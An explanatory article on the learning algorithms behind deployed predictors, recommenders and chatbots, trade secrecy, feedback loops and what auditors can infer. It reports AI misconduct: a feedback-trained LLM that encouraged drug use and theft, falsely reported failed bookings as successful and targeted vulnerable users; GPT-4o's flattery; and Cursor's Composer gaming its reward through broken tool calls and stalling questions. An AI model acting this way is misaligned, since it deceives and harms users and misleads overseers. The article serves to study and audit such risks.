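# Secret learning algorithms and what outside auditors can find out about how a deployed predictor learns

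## What does a deployed predictor learn from, and what do developers keep secret?

A predictor is a system that its developer trains to match or anticipate what people or the world will do. Its outputs may be forecasts, scores, rankings or text. Examples include a video app's recommender, a bank's credit score, a hospital's estimate of which patients will soon return, and a chatbot. Many predictors keep learning from their users after release, when their outputs may already have changed what those users watch, buy or believe. Such a predictor may only adapt to its users, or it may also score better by changing them. Which happens depends on how it learns, and developers commonly keep that secret.

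### One turn of the cycle

Recommenders show the process most plainly, although each company describes only part of its own system. The social network X (2026), in an overview of its published code, explains how its "For You" feed ranks posts. For each user and each post, a neural network estimates the probability of fifteen reactions, among them a like, a reply, a click and a report to the moderators. A formula then adds them up:

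score = Σ (weight of the reaction × probability of the reaction)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. After some adjustments, such as preventing one author from filling the feed, the user sees the highest-scoring posts.

The app logs whether the user reacts to an item or scrolls past it. A missing like means little in the first seconds, because the user may still like the item. The kind of pipeline that *CS3* (2026) describes therefore waits before turning the log entry for each displayed item into a training example. Training on the new examples then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs. Speed matters commercially, and *Monolith* (2022), which describes a recommender in production use, concludes that the live system should receive fresh parameters as often as possible.

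Engineers also redesign the model, which is a slower process than these updates. They usually decide whether to keep a new version by running an A/B test, in which one group of users gets the new version and another keeps the old one. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, ran such a test on part of its advertising system for seven days in September 2026, with 5 percent of traffic in each group. Advertising spending rose by 5.157 percent, according to *OneLatent* (2026), and the new version went on to serve all traffic. For an earlier Kuaishou system, the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) instead lists gains on the main app of 0.54 percent in time spent in the app and 1.98 percent in watch time. That system came to handle a quarter of the traffic in the app's main feeds.

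At YouTube, agents built on large language models now propose the redesigns. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes a fast loop that screens candidates offline and a slow loop that tests the remaining ones on live users and evaluates them by a hierarchy of business metrics. The company reports that, on average, the agents' improvements beat 64 percent of the manual launches from the previous six months on the YouTube-wide metric.

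Developers may compare live versions of a model on a different measure from the one it was trained to predict. For example, they may train a model to predict clicks but keep it because it raised watch time. Their choice between versions can therefore favour an effect on users that nobody included in the training objective.

### The five parts of a learning algorithm

People use "the algorithm" to mean either the trained model or the learning algorithm. The trained model is the fixed function that ranks videos or writes text at a given moment. The learning algorithm is everything that turns data into the next version of that function.

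TikTok's American business shows why the difference matters. Under a January 2026 deal, a new US venture licenses the proprietary algorithm of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). Silver Lake, one of the investors, said in a press release, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, that the venture will also retrain the recommender on American users' data. Retraining can make the US model rank videos differently from its counterpart abroad, even if the rest of the recipe stays the same.

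A learning algorithm has five parts:

- The objective is the quantity that training tries to improve, such as the accuracy of predicted clicks or the total time a user watches.
- The data source settles whose reactions count, from which period, and whether the predictor's own outputs had already influenced them.
- The update rule is the procedure by which new data change the parameters. It also fixes which earlier outputs get credit for a later result.
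- The update schedule sets how often the model changes and how long the developer waits for reactions to come in.
- Selection among versions covers the tests and measures by which the developer keeps one version and drops another.

Chatbots have the same five parts, and a failure at OpenAI in April 2025 illustrates two of them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which changed the objective. In the A/B test, users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched it. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company's early assessment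 was that the ratings and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause this behaviour. This is the developer's account of its own system. An outsider who had only chatted with the model could have noticed the flattery but could not have learned its cause from the chats.

Developers publish some of the five parts and hold back others. When X released code for its feed in January 2026, it left out the weights in the scoring formula "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). In 2023 the company had disclosed that a reply counted for as much as 27 retweets. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* adds that outsiders cannot tell which user interactions X trained on, or from what period. In the 2023 release, the company, then called Twitter, published code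 for training its models but not the trained models, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out, so nobody outside could run them. In May 2026 X added a miniature trained model that outsiders can run, but its overview still does not explain how often the company retrains the deployed model or how it chooses between versions.

Research papers from industry omit similar details. In *DIRECTOR* (2026), Kuaishou's engineers compare a new system with the one already in production but don't disclose the older system's full architecture, citing confidentiality. Readers therefore can't tell exactly what the reported improvement is measured against.

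Much of this withheld material is legally a trade secret, which is information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. Unlike a patent, trade secret protection does not require the owner to publish the information, and it lasts only while the information stays secret.

### Predictions that change what they predict

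Unlike weather forecasts, predictions about people often affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which strains the borrower's budget and can cause the default. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses this case as an example of a self-fulfilling prediction. Its example of a self-defeating prediction is a hospital model that flags a patient as likely to return soon after discharge. The hospital arranges extra care that keeps the patient well, which makes the prediction look wrong.

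In both cases the outcome can enter the data for the next round of training. This is a feedback loop, in which a predictor's outputs change people or events that later become its training data.

A self-fulfilling prediction can hide a fault in the predictor because it comes true anyway. In *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, the philosophers King and Mertens imagine two police captains who receive daily forecasts of crime hotspots. Neither knows that a software bug has made the forecasts essentially random. The first captain sends extra patrols to the predicted places, the patrols record more crime there, and the forecasts appear to come true. The second captain uses the forecasts only to share out the hard shifts and keeps the number of patrols in each area the same. After a month she sees that the forecasts do not match the crime figures, and she starts looking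 for the fault.

King and Mertens call the first captain's situation one of "errors without error signals". Besides any particular harm these errors cause, they go undetected by the usual check on a predictor, which is to compare its forecasts with what happened. That check does reveal the errors in self-defeating predictions. In a complicated setting it may be the only check available, and a diligent auditor who relies on it will certify the faulty system. A controlled trial in which nobody acts on the predictions for one group would expose the problem, but King and Mertens note that people often need to act on predictions before anyone can run such a trial.

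In their example, the extra patrols could have raised the recorded crime rate just by being there to record it, without changing how anyone behaved. Similarly, a recommender that shows more cooking videos will log more clicks on them even if no user's taste has changed. The recommender may also have changed users by leading them to like cooking, but the log looks much the same either way.

### Manipulation risk

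Manipulation risk is the risk that a predictor improves its score by changing people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour in ways they would reject if they understood them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommender that steers users into a long video series. The users keep watching because they have already put in so many hours, and the system gets engagement from people who are no longer interested.

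Honest persuasion is open because listeners generally know that the speaker wants to change their minds, and can resist. Few users of a feed know how it works, so it is unclear whether a recommender influences them openly, even when nobody intends to hide anything.

A predictor's influence can also be accidental. The bank's credit model may push a borrower into default even though nothing in its training favoured scores that produce defaults. The borrower is no better off, but the bank can remedy accidental influence by changing how it uses the score. If the learning process favours the influence instead, retraining will tend to bring it back.

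The hard part of the definition is the word "endorse". Carroll and colleagues point out that comparing users before and after they use a recommender isn't enough, because people change anyway and many changes are welcome, as when a news recommender keeps someone informed. One proposal is to estimate how preferences would have shifted without the recommender and use that as the baseline. Carroll and colleagues found no consensus definition of manipulation by AI systems and no reliable way to measure it.

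Carroll and colleagues are more definite about where to look for the cause. They argue that one often needs the entire training setup, not just the objective, to tell whether a system benefits from a human's behaviour. Earlier work had suggested that the objective was enough. But a language model that imitates manipulative text from the internet, for example, gets the habit from its data source. A reviewer who obtains only the objective has one of the five parts of the setup and may still misjudge the system.

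### Four kinds of access

Which parts a reviewer can examine depends on the access the developer grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels. With black-box access, a reviewer can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access opens the trained model itself, including its weights (its internal parameters, not the weights in X's scoring formula) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer). Outside-the-box access covers information about development and deployment, such as source code, training data, documents and internal test results.

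Training access, a fourth kind, lets an auditor have the learning algorithm run on data, or in a simulated environment, that the auditor supplies. The auditor can then see how the developer's own procedure changes the model. This goes further than fine-tuning (training a finished model a little more), which Casper and colleagues count as white-box access. An auditor who fine-tunes a model with their own procedure learns only how that model can change.

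| Part of the learning algorithm | Black-box access | White-box access | Outside-the-box access | Training access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Hints, from what the outputs favour | Hints, such as which reactions the model predicts | Yes, in code and documents | Its effects on the supplied data |
| Data source | Traces in the outputs | Traces in the weights | Yes, in data records and documents | No, since the reviewer supplies the data |
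| Update rule | Not from a single moment's outputs | Not from a single version | Yes, in the code | Its effects, directly |
| Update schedule | Dates of visible changes, with repeated queries | Differences between versions, if the reviewer gets several | Yes, in deployment logs | Only if the run reproduces it |
| Selection among versions | No | No | Yes, in records of live comparisons | Only if the run includes that step |

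White-box access gives a reviewer the deepest view of a model, with all its weights visible, but according to Casper and colleagues' overview of audit techniques, it does not let the reviewer evaluate the developer's methods, data or source code. That requires outside-the-box access, which varies a great deal in practice. A short summary sheet reveals far less than complete training records. The table's "yes" entries also hold only if the documents are complete and describe the system in use.

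Outsiders most often have black-box access, which can miss differences in how predictors learn. Suppose two video apps today give the same click probability to every video for every user. The first app's learning algorithm scores each prediction only by the user's immediate reaction. The second app's algorithm also counts that user's clicks over the following months, so a version that gradually makes its users more predictable, or more reluctant to leave, scores better in training. A reviewer who queries both apps today will get identical answers, although only the second app's learning algorithm rewards it for changing its users.

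## Which features of the learning algorithm decide whether a predictor gains by changing people?

A video app that counts only immediate reactions can still end up rewarding its recommender for changing users. This can happen when a developer adds a step to the learning algorithm, without changing the measure of success. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this in a series of small experiments.

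Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a predictor's future inputs or targets caused by its own outputs. A recommender can cause one by driving some users away, which changes whose behavior it has to predict, or by changing what the remaining users like. Such a shift can also be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crashes it predicts.

### Incentives present, revealed and pursued

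Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is *revealed* to the learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would adopt the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually adopts the behaviour.

A developer might score a recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks. If some users are harder to predict than others, driving those users away would raise its accuracy, so an incentive to do so is present. A myopic learner gets credit only for the current prediction, so it gains nothing when a hard-to-predict user leaves next month, and the incentive stays hidden. An outer loop that compares whole versions of the learner after some time can reveal the incentive. Even then, the learner may not pursue it, perhaps because working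 out which recommendations drive people away is too hard.

The incentive is difficult to test for because a recommender that doesn't change its users may have a learning algorithm that hides the incentive, or it may be too weak to exploit a revealed one. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its algorithm reveals.

Hiding the incentive to change people does not give the learner an incentive to keep them as they are. Users can still change their minds after reading a good argument in their feed, and Krueger and colleagues think allowing this is usually better than having the system try to prevent it.

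### A guessing test and a game against oneself

In each round of the first test, the learner guesses two numbers, y₁ and y₂, with no information to go on. Both vary randomly around zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for y₂, y₁ will be exactly zero in the next round.

The score is the squared error. For a number that averages zero and has variance v, a guess of g has an expected squared error of v + g². Guessing slightly more than 0.5 for y₂ therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and reduces the expected error in the next round by the whole variance of y₁. If that variance is larger than 0.25, a learner does better over time by guessing badly on y₂.

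Plain gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, passes this test. After each round it moves each guess a little towards the number that came up. The values of y₂ average zero, so the guess for y₂ settles near zero. The update doesn't connect that guess with the easier y₁ one round later.

Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop called population-based training, which tunes learners automatically by training many of them side by side. After a set number of steps, called the interval, it ranks the learners by their score on the last step, replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. If chance pushes one learner's guess for y₂ above 0.5, its y₁ becomes easy to predict, so the learner can rank well and the outer loop can copy it. In large populations the learners often failed the test, even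 though the score was still the squared error.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward in the current round by 1/2 and lowers it in the next round by 1. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the learner's discount factor (the weight it puts on later rewards) to zero, so that only the current reward should count. A properly myopic learner should therefore defect. Cooperation is the failure here because it means the learner is giving up current reward to improve its own future conditions, as a recommender would if it worked to make its users easier to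 predict.

The baseline learners almost always defected without an outer loop, but they often cooperated under population-based training. They cooperated more often when the population was larger or the interval between the outer loop's copying steps was shorter. A larger population is more likely to contain a learner that cooperates by luck, and a shorter interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy that learner.

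Some learners cooperated even with an interval of one step, when the outer loop's time horizon is no longer than the learner's. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop was exploiting a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it tends to be in the better row of the table when learners are ranked. To separate this from the effect of a longer time horizon, they ran a different outer loop, which rewarded learners for their total over the interval. With this loop, learners cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step.

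They also tried Q-learning with no outer loop. Q-learning averages the rewards that followed each action and mostly takes the action with the higher average. If both rows of the table came up equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But the learner tends to repeat itself, so most of its defections follow another defection (top left of the table, −1/2) and most of its cooperation follows cooperation (bottom right, 0). The two averages can end up almost equal, and then cooperation persists. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time.

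Those five runs were part of a larger set of 30, of which 10 failed. All of them began from a special setup with one invented memory of a bad outcome from defecting. Without such a start, the learner always defected. The experiment shows that a discount factor of zero, which a reviewer could find in the code within minutes, doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it doesn't suggest that Q-learning fails often.

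### The simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender predicted which article a user would click and put its top choice first. The user's interest in that type of article then rose, and their loyalty to the service changed depending on how much the top article appealed to them. Twenty learners each started with their own copy of the same audience. The team ran 20 trials with the outer loop, which copied the more accurate learners every ten steps, and 20 without it.

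With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests shifted faster, and interests shifted further. Faster learning could explain the faster shift, so it is more informative to compare learners of equal accuracy. Learners with the outer loop caused less shift than the others when accuracy was below 60 percent and more when it was above, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. A developer who tested a weak early version might therefore wrongly conclude that the outer loop was harmless.

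Krueger and colleagues built these toy environments so that shift would occur, and they describe the news simulation as an extremely crude representation of reality. The results also held only when the starting audience was an even mix of types and the audience changed faster than individual tastes. The experiments cannot be used to estimate how often real recommenders behave like this.

They do show that a predictor's metric doesn't determine by itself whether the predictor gains by changing people. The news recommenders were scored on how accurately they predicted clicks, both with and without the outer loop. Outsiders who have a company's objective, or even its full scoring formula, would still need to know how far ahead its learning process gives credit and how it selects among versions.

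Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which also changes the algorithm but not the metric. It rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that makes its environment easier soon moves on and a rival gets the benefit. In both small tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20 percent in a population of ten with an interval of one step. It also stopped Q-learning from mostly cooperating. In the news simulation, it did not noticeably reduce the shift. Krueger and colleagues think this was probably because the audiences had diverged, so what worked for one no longer worked for the next.

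### Does a live comparison of versions act as an outer loop?

Choosing between versions of a predictor with A/B tests may have the same effect as training, though companies rarely describe it that way. This is an inference from the results of Krueger and colleagues, who did not study A/B tests. Suppose a video company tests versions A and B for three months and keeps the one that retains a larger share of its users. If version B happens to retain more by getting people hooked on long series, the company will keep it, even if both versions were trained only on immediate clicks. If the company repeats this with B's successors, the predictor can accumulate features that change users, even if no engineer intends this.

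The pressure is probably weaker at a company than in the experiments. Population-based training compared as many as 1,000 learners at a time and copied their parameters directly, whereas a company tests far fewer versions and may carry over only the winning design. Its staff can also reject a version that has the best retention but looks bad in other ways. A week-long test like Kuaishou's leaves little time for users' tastes to change. But automated agents like those at YouTube could propose and test many more versions than engineers would.

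How the company assigns users to versions also matters. If it reassigned them at random every day, a version would seldom serve the users it had changed, much as in context swapping. Most of the relevant details (how long the tests run, how users are assigned, and which measure decides the result) are in company records rather than in the training code.

A developer can also extend the horizon openly, by training the recommender to maximise engagement over a long period. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compared such a recommender with a myopic one in simulation. The long-horizon system achieved higher engagement, 7.49 against 5.71, but did worse on the paper's measures of unwanted changes in preferences. An outsider with the training code could see that horizon, but would not see a retention test that has the same effect after training.

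### Can a pure predictor steer people?

Some predictors learn in a way that seems to rule out steering people. After each forecast, the update moves the model towards the answer it should have given. With squared error, the correction is proportional to the forecast minus the outcome, and the calculation treats the outcome as fixed, even if the forecast helped cause it. A reward-maximising learner has no such answer to move towards. It tries different outputs, and the update makes the ones that scored well more likely, including any that scored well because they changed somebody.

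In October 2019, users of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, informally debated whether the first kind of learning is safe. Abram Demski had written a story about how the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary machine that makes predictions about the world, might produce self-fulfilling prophecies. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that it would not do so by default, and offered $100 to the first commenter who could explain clearly what might go wrong. Nobody ran an experiment, so the arguments on both sides rest on reasoning alone.

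A self-fulfilling prophecy is a fixed point, meaning a prediction that still comes true after people have heard it. John_Maxwell's example is a stock analyst who believes that a company is overvalued. She realises that saying so will make investors sell, which would make her prediction false. She therefore looks for a prediction that will still be true after she publishes it. Ordinary prediction doesn't include this search. In this view, a machine learning system is a "dualist" that treats data about itself like any other data. It cannot take its own answer into account while still computing it. If it simulated itself, the simulation would contain another simulation, and so on without end, unless a rough model replaced the inner ones.

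Lukas Finnveden replied in the comments that the answer depends on where the training data come from. He agreed that a model that learns from a fixed record of the past, and that the developer then freezes, probably won't look for fixed points. But he argued that if the model makes live predictions and trains on what happens next, models that find fixed points will score better, so training will favour them. John_Maxwell objected that this sounded like reinforcement learning, and that gradient descent does not simulate the future. Finnveden answered that developers could easily believe they were doing ordinary supervised learning when their setup had become closer to reinforcement learning.

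Krueger and colleagues' guessing test partly supports each of them. Learners trained by gradient descent ignored how their guesses affected later rounds, even though they were learning from live outcomes. But when an outer loop selected among learners by their results, some exploited this effect.

Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, showed that a predictor can steer events with no outer loop, no self-model and no reward for steering. In her example there are two possible outcomes, A and B. If the machine predicts A, then A happens 99 percent of the time. If it predicts B, then B always happens. The machine knows nothing of this. It estimates how often each outcome occurs and makes its predictions at random in those proportions. Suppose it predicts B with frequency f. The actual frequency of B is then

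f + 0.01 × (1 − f)

which is larger than f whenever f is below 1. So the machine raises its estimate, predicts B more often, and sees B more often still, until it predicts nothing else. A world in which A nearly always happened can turn into one in which only B does, and accuracy improves by no more than one percentage point.

The result depends on how the machine chooses which outcome to announce. If it instead announced whichever outcome it thought likelier, and started out believing A was likelier, it would keep predicting A and be right 99 percent of the time. Both end states are performatively stable, or very close to it, meaning that the predictor fits the data that arise while it is in use. A reviewer who looked only at what the training rewards would find no reason to expect B.

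Demski's own comment describes a similar case involving a person. Someone often asks the machine what they will do, and tends to do what it says if they can. Their behaviour becomes a bit more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and its predictions then work even better as suggestions. Demski argues that the machine and the person together search for a fixed point, though neither is searching for one alone.

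### What the algorithm leaves open

The commenters also disagreed about whether a predictor would come to model itself, and they did not settle the question. Evan Hubinger thought that a capable one probably would. He argued that if the training data contain enough about the predictor, the model will hold the same information twice, once in the part that makes predictions and once in its model of the world. Machine learning tends to favour simple models, and using one copy for both is simpler, so the model would no longer be a dualist. John_Maxwell countered that training data usually contain little about the model itself, and that it would have to learn such things by observation, just as people have to study neuroscience to learn how their brains work.

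The main objection to relying on disclosure comes from Hubinger's argument about inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. A reviewer who had the complete learning algorithm could work out which behaviours it rewards. But several models may earn the same score, and the reviewer usually can't tell from the code which one training will produce. One might simply predict well, while another might have learned that its predictions affect the outcome.

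The Q-learning runs used the same code, rewards and starting setup, yet by chance some learners kept cooperating and others always defected. Disclosure can still reveal an incentive that should not be there, but a reviewer who wants to know whether the system acts on it has to look at the trained model or run the training.

### Training on users' approval

The question is more pressing for chatbots because developers can train them directly on users' reactions to their answers, such as a thumbs-up. A chatbot that talks a user into a better opinion of its answer gains within the same conversation, so making the learner myopic offers little protection.

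Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model. In each round they collected its conversations, marked them as good or bad according to the simulated users' ratings, and trained it on those marks. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging users to take drugs or commit theft if that was what they wanted to hear. As a booking assistant, it reported failed bookings as successful. Larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

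Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which only 2 percent of users would. The model learned to recognise these users from their background details and gave everyone else sensible advice. After training, it scored no worse than before on public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language.

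Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. When another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations but improved the benchmark scores.

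A language model used as a judge could often spot the blatant cases, but only when given conversations like those in the training data. Williams and colleagues note that only the party that trains the model can run such a check. An outside auditor who doesn't know which users the model learned from may never ask the question that sets off the behaviour.

The experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers chose how those users would respond. Conversations lasted just one or two turns. Attempts with up to ten turns made the training unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm, so the study provides little evidence about slow changes in what people believe. The paper also describes a concurrent study by Wen and others, with real people, in which training on annotators' feedback taught models to mislead the annotators about whether an answer was correct.

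*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how much participants' beliefs and decisions change. Such experiments can show that a finished model manipulates people, but not which part of its training, if any, rewarded manipulation.

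Meanwhile the company behind Cursor, a code editor, has described training on real users at high speed. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next action and offers it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains that the model handles over 400 million requests a day and learns by reinforcement from which suggestions people accept. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

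0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to show the suggestion whenever p is above 25 percent. Collecting data from a new version for the next training step took one and a half to two hours.

Cursor looks like a predictor to its users, but its developer trains it to maximise reward. The model is meant to raise its reward by guessing better and staying silent when unsure, but getting programmers used to accepting suggestions would also raise it. The simplified formula gives a suggestion no credit for its effect on later ones, so individual updates should not encourage the model to change users' habits, though comparing whole versions of the model might still favour one that does. Jain reports that the new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Better judgement about when to stay silent would produce those figures, so they are not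 evidence that users changed.

In March 2026 the company reported doing the same with Composer, its model for larger coding tasks, and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe two ways the model learned to exploit its reward. The training process originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, such as a failed attempt to read a file, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail and thereby avoid the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The company fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures and the second by changing the reward.

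These are real cases of a deployed model responding to an incentive that its developer had not meant to create. Composer exploited the scoring without needing to change anyone's beliefs, so they are not cases of manipulation. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will complain. That seems right for broken code, but it is less reassuring for an influence that users don't notice or have come to like.

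The sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 was an influence that users liked, at least at first. OpenAI had added a thumbs-up signal as one of several rewards, and it believes that its changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A list of the signals without their relative weights would therefore not have been enough to predict the result. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before launch, and the results of its other behaviour tests generally looked good.

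OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier account of the same episode, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should reduce the reward for momentary flattery, but by Krueger and colleagues' reasoning, it could also extend the period over which a predictor can gain by changing a user. Much would depend on how OpenAI measures satisfaction, since asking people months later whether the advice helped them is very different from counting how many still use the product.

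Outsiders learned about the added reward signal from OpenAI, which admitted that its release notes had said too little about the changes. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' discussions, shows that users explained the flattery in very different ways. Many thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose to keep people using it. Others blamed the human writing in its training data or training on human ratings, and some blamed users themselves.

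## Can the learning algorithm be inferred from the predictions?

The users who tried to explain ChatGPT's flattery had only its answers to go on, but a reviewer who queries a predictor systematically can sometimes learn more. Researchers have worked out from outputs alone which training procedure produced a small image classifier, and whether one language model was derived from another. But queries can't distinguish learners whose outputs are identical, like the two video apps with the same click probabilities. Observing what happens after the forecasts can help, provided the reviewer already knows a good deal about the rest of the system.

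### Stable and optimal predictors

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, supplied the standard vocabulary for predictors that influence what they predict. They describe a predictor by its parameters θ and write D(θ) for the data that arise while it is in use. If the loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the predictor's error on a single case z, its performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

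PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ)

A predictor is performatively optimal if no other predictor has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other predictor would do better on the data that arise while it is in use:

θ_stable = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ_stable)

The definition of stability holds the data fixed while it compares predictors. The definition of optimality lets the data change with each candidate.

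Ordinary retraining looks for a stable predictor. Each round fits the model to the data that arose under the previous version:

θ_next = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ_now)

If this procedure settles on a model, that model is a stable point, because another round returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the procedure settles if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. If any one of these conditions fails, it may not settle.

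A steering learner, by contrast, accounts for its own influence by evaluating each candidate model on the data that model would bring about, so it looks for the optimum. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proposes building such learners in two steps. The developer first estimates how the data respond to different models, then picks the model with the lowest loss according to that estimate.

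A developer could want this just for accuracy, since a stable predictor can be very bad. In a simplified version of an example from Miller and colleagues, the data consist of one number, z = εθ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by ε, so with ε = 0.75, θ shrinks towards zero. The performative risk is (1/2 − ε)θ², or −θ²/4, which is highest at zero, so retraining leads to the worst predictor available.

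Stability is much easier for a reviewer to check than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is a property of a single model, so it can be tested on the data that arose under that model. Confirming that a model is optimal requires comparing it with every other possible model, each on the data that it would have caused. A reviewer with good outcome records can therefore show that a predictor is not stable, but can't show that it is optimal without knowing how people would have reacted to predictors that nobody deployed.

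### Two learners with the same forecasts

A small example, adapted from a biased coin in Perdomo and colleagues' paper, makes the difference concrete. A language app tells each new user how likely they are to finish a course. Half of the users have finished a course before (x = +1) and half have not (x = −1). The app's forecast is 1/2 + θx. A high forecast encourages users and a low one discourages them, so the true chance of finishing is

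1/2 + (μ + εθ)x

Here μ measures how much a user's history matters by itself, and ε measures how strongly the forecast affects people. The app's loss is the squared error.

Write q for μ + εθ, so that the true chance is 1/2 + qx. The expected squared error is then

(1/4 − q²) + (q − θ)²

The first part is pure chance, which shrinks as the outcomes become more one-sided. The second part is the error in the forecast itself.

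A retraining learner treats q as a fact about the world and sets θ equal to it. It settles where θ = μ + εθ, which gives

θ = μ/(1 − ε)

A steering learner knows that q depends on θ. Substituting μ + εθ for q gives the performative risk

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

For ε below 1/2, this is lowest at

θ = μ/(1 − 2ε)

The steering learner exaggerates. It accepts some error in its forecasts because exaggerated forecasts make users' behaviour more one-sided and therefore easier to predict.

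Let ε be 0.2. A retraining learner in a world where μ is 0.16 settles at 0.16/0.8 = 0.2. A steering learner in a world where μ is 0.12 chooses 0.12/0.6, which is also 0.2. Both apps predict a 70 percent chance for experienced users and a 30 percent chance for the others. A reviewer who sends a million queries to each will get the same two numbers. Knowing μ would reveal which learner each app uses, but that requires measuring how users behave when the forecasts don't influence them.

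Outcomes do separate the two apps. Among users with a forecast of 20 percent, 20 percent finish in the first case (0.16 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2) and 16 percent in the second (0.12 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16). About 1,000 recorded outcomes from such users would usually be enough to tell these rates apart. The reviewer can notice that forecasts and outcomes disagree without knowing μ or ε. If an experiment has measured ε, the reviewer can also check the size of the gap, which for a steering learner in this example should be exactly εθ, or four percentage points.

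Steering discourages users only slightly more than retraining does. Among inexperienced users in the world where μ is 0.12, 38 percent would finish if the app told everyone 50 percent. Under retraining, which settles at a forecast of 35 percent, 35 percent finish, and under steering 34 percent do. Three points of that four-point drop therefore occur even under retraining, which does not reward discouraging users. Both apps have an incentive to steer, since steering lowers the average squared error from 0.2275 to 0.226, but only the steering learner responds to it.

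### What a mismatch can and cannot prove

The comparison with outcomes assumes the reviewer knows the loss. Suppose the app's training counts errors on users who finish about 1.2 times as heavily as errors on those who drop out. Even without steering, a retraining learner that can set its forecast freely for each group would then forecast 70 percent for a group in which 66 percent finish.

The reviewer also has to know what the model can express. If the app can't distinguish younger users from older ones, it may forecast 70 percent for both groups, although 74 percent of younger users and 66 percent of older users finish. A reviewer whose records cover mainly older users would find the same four-point gap.

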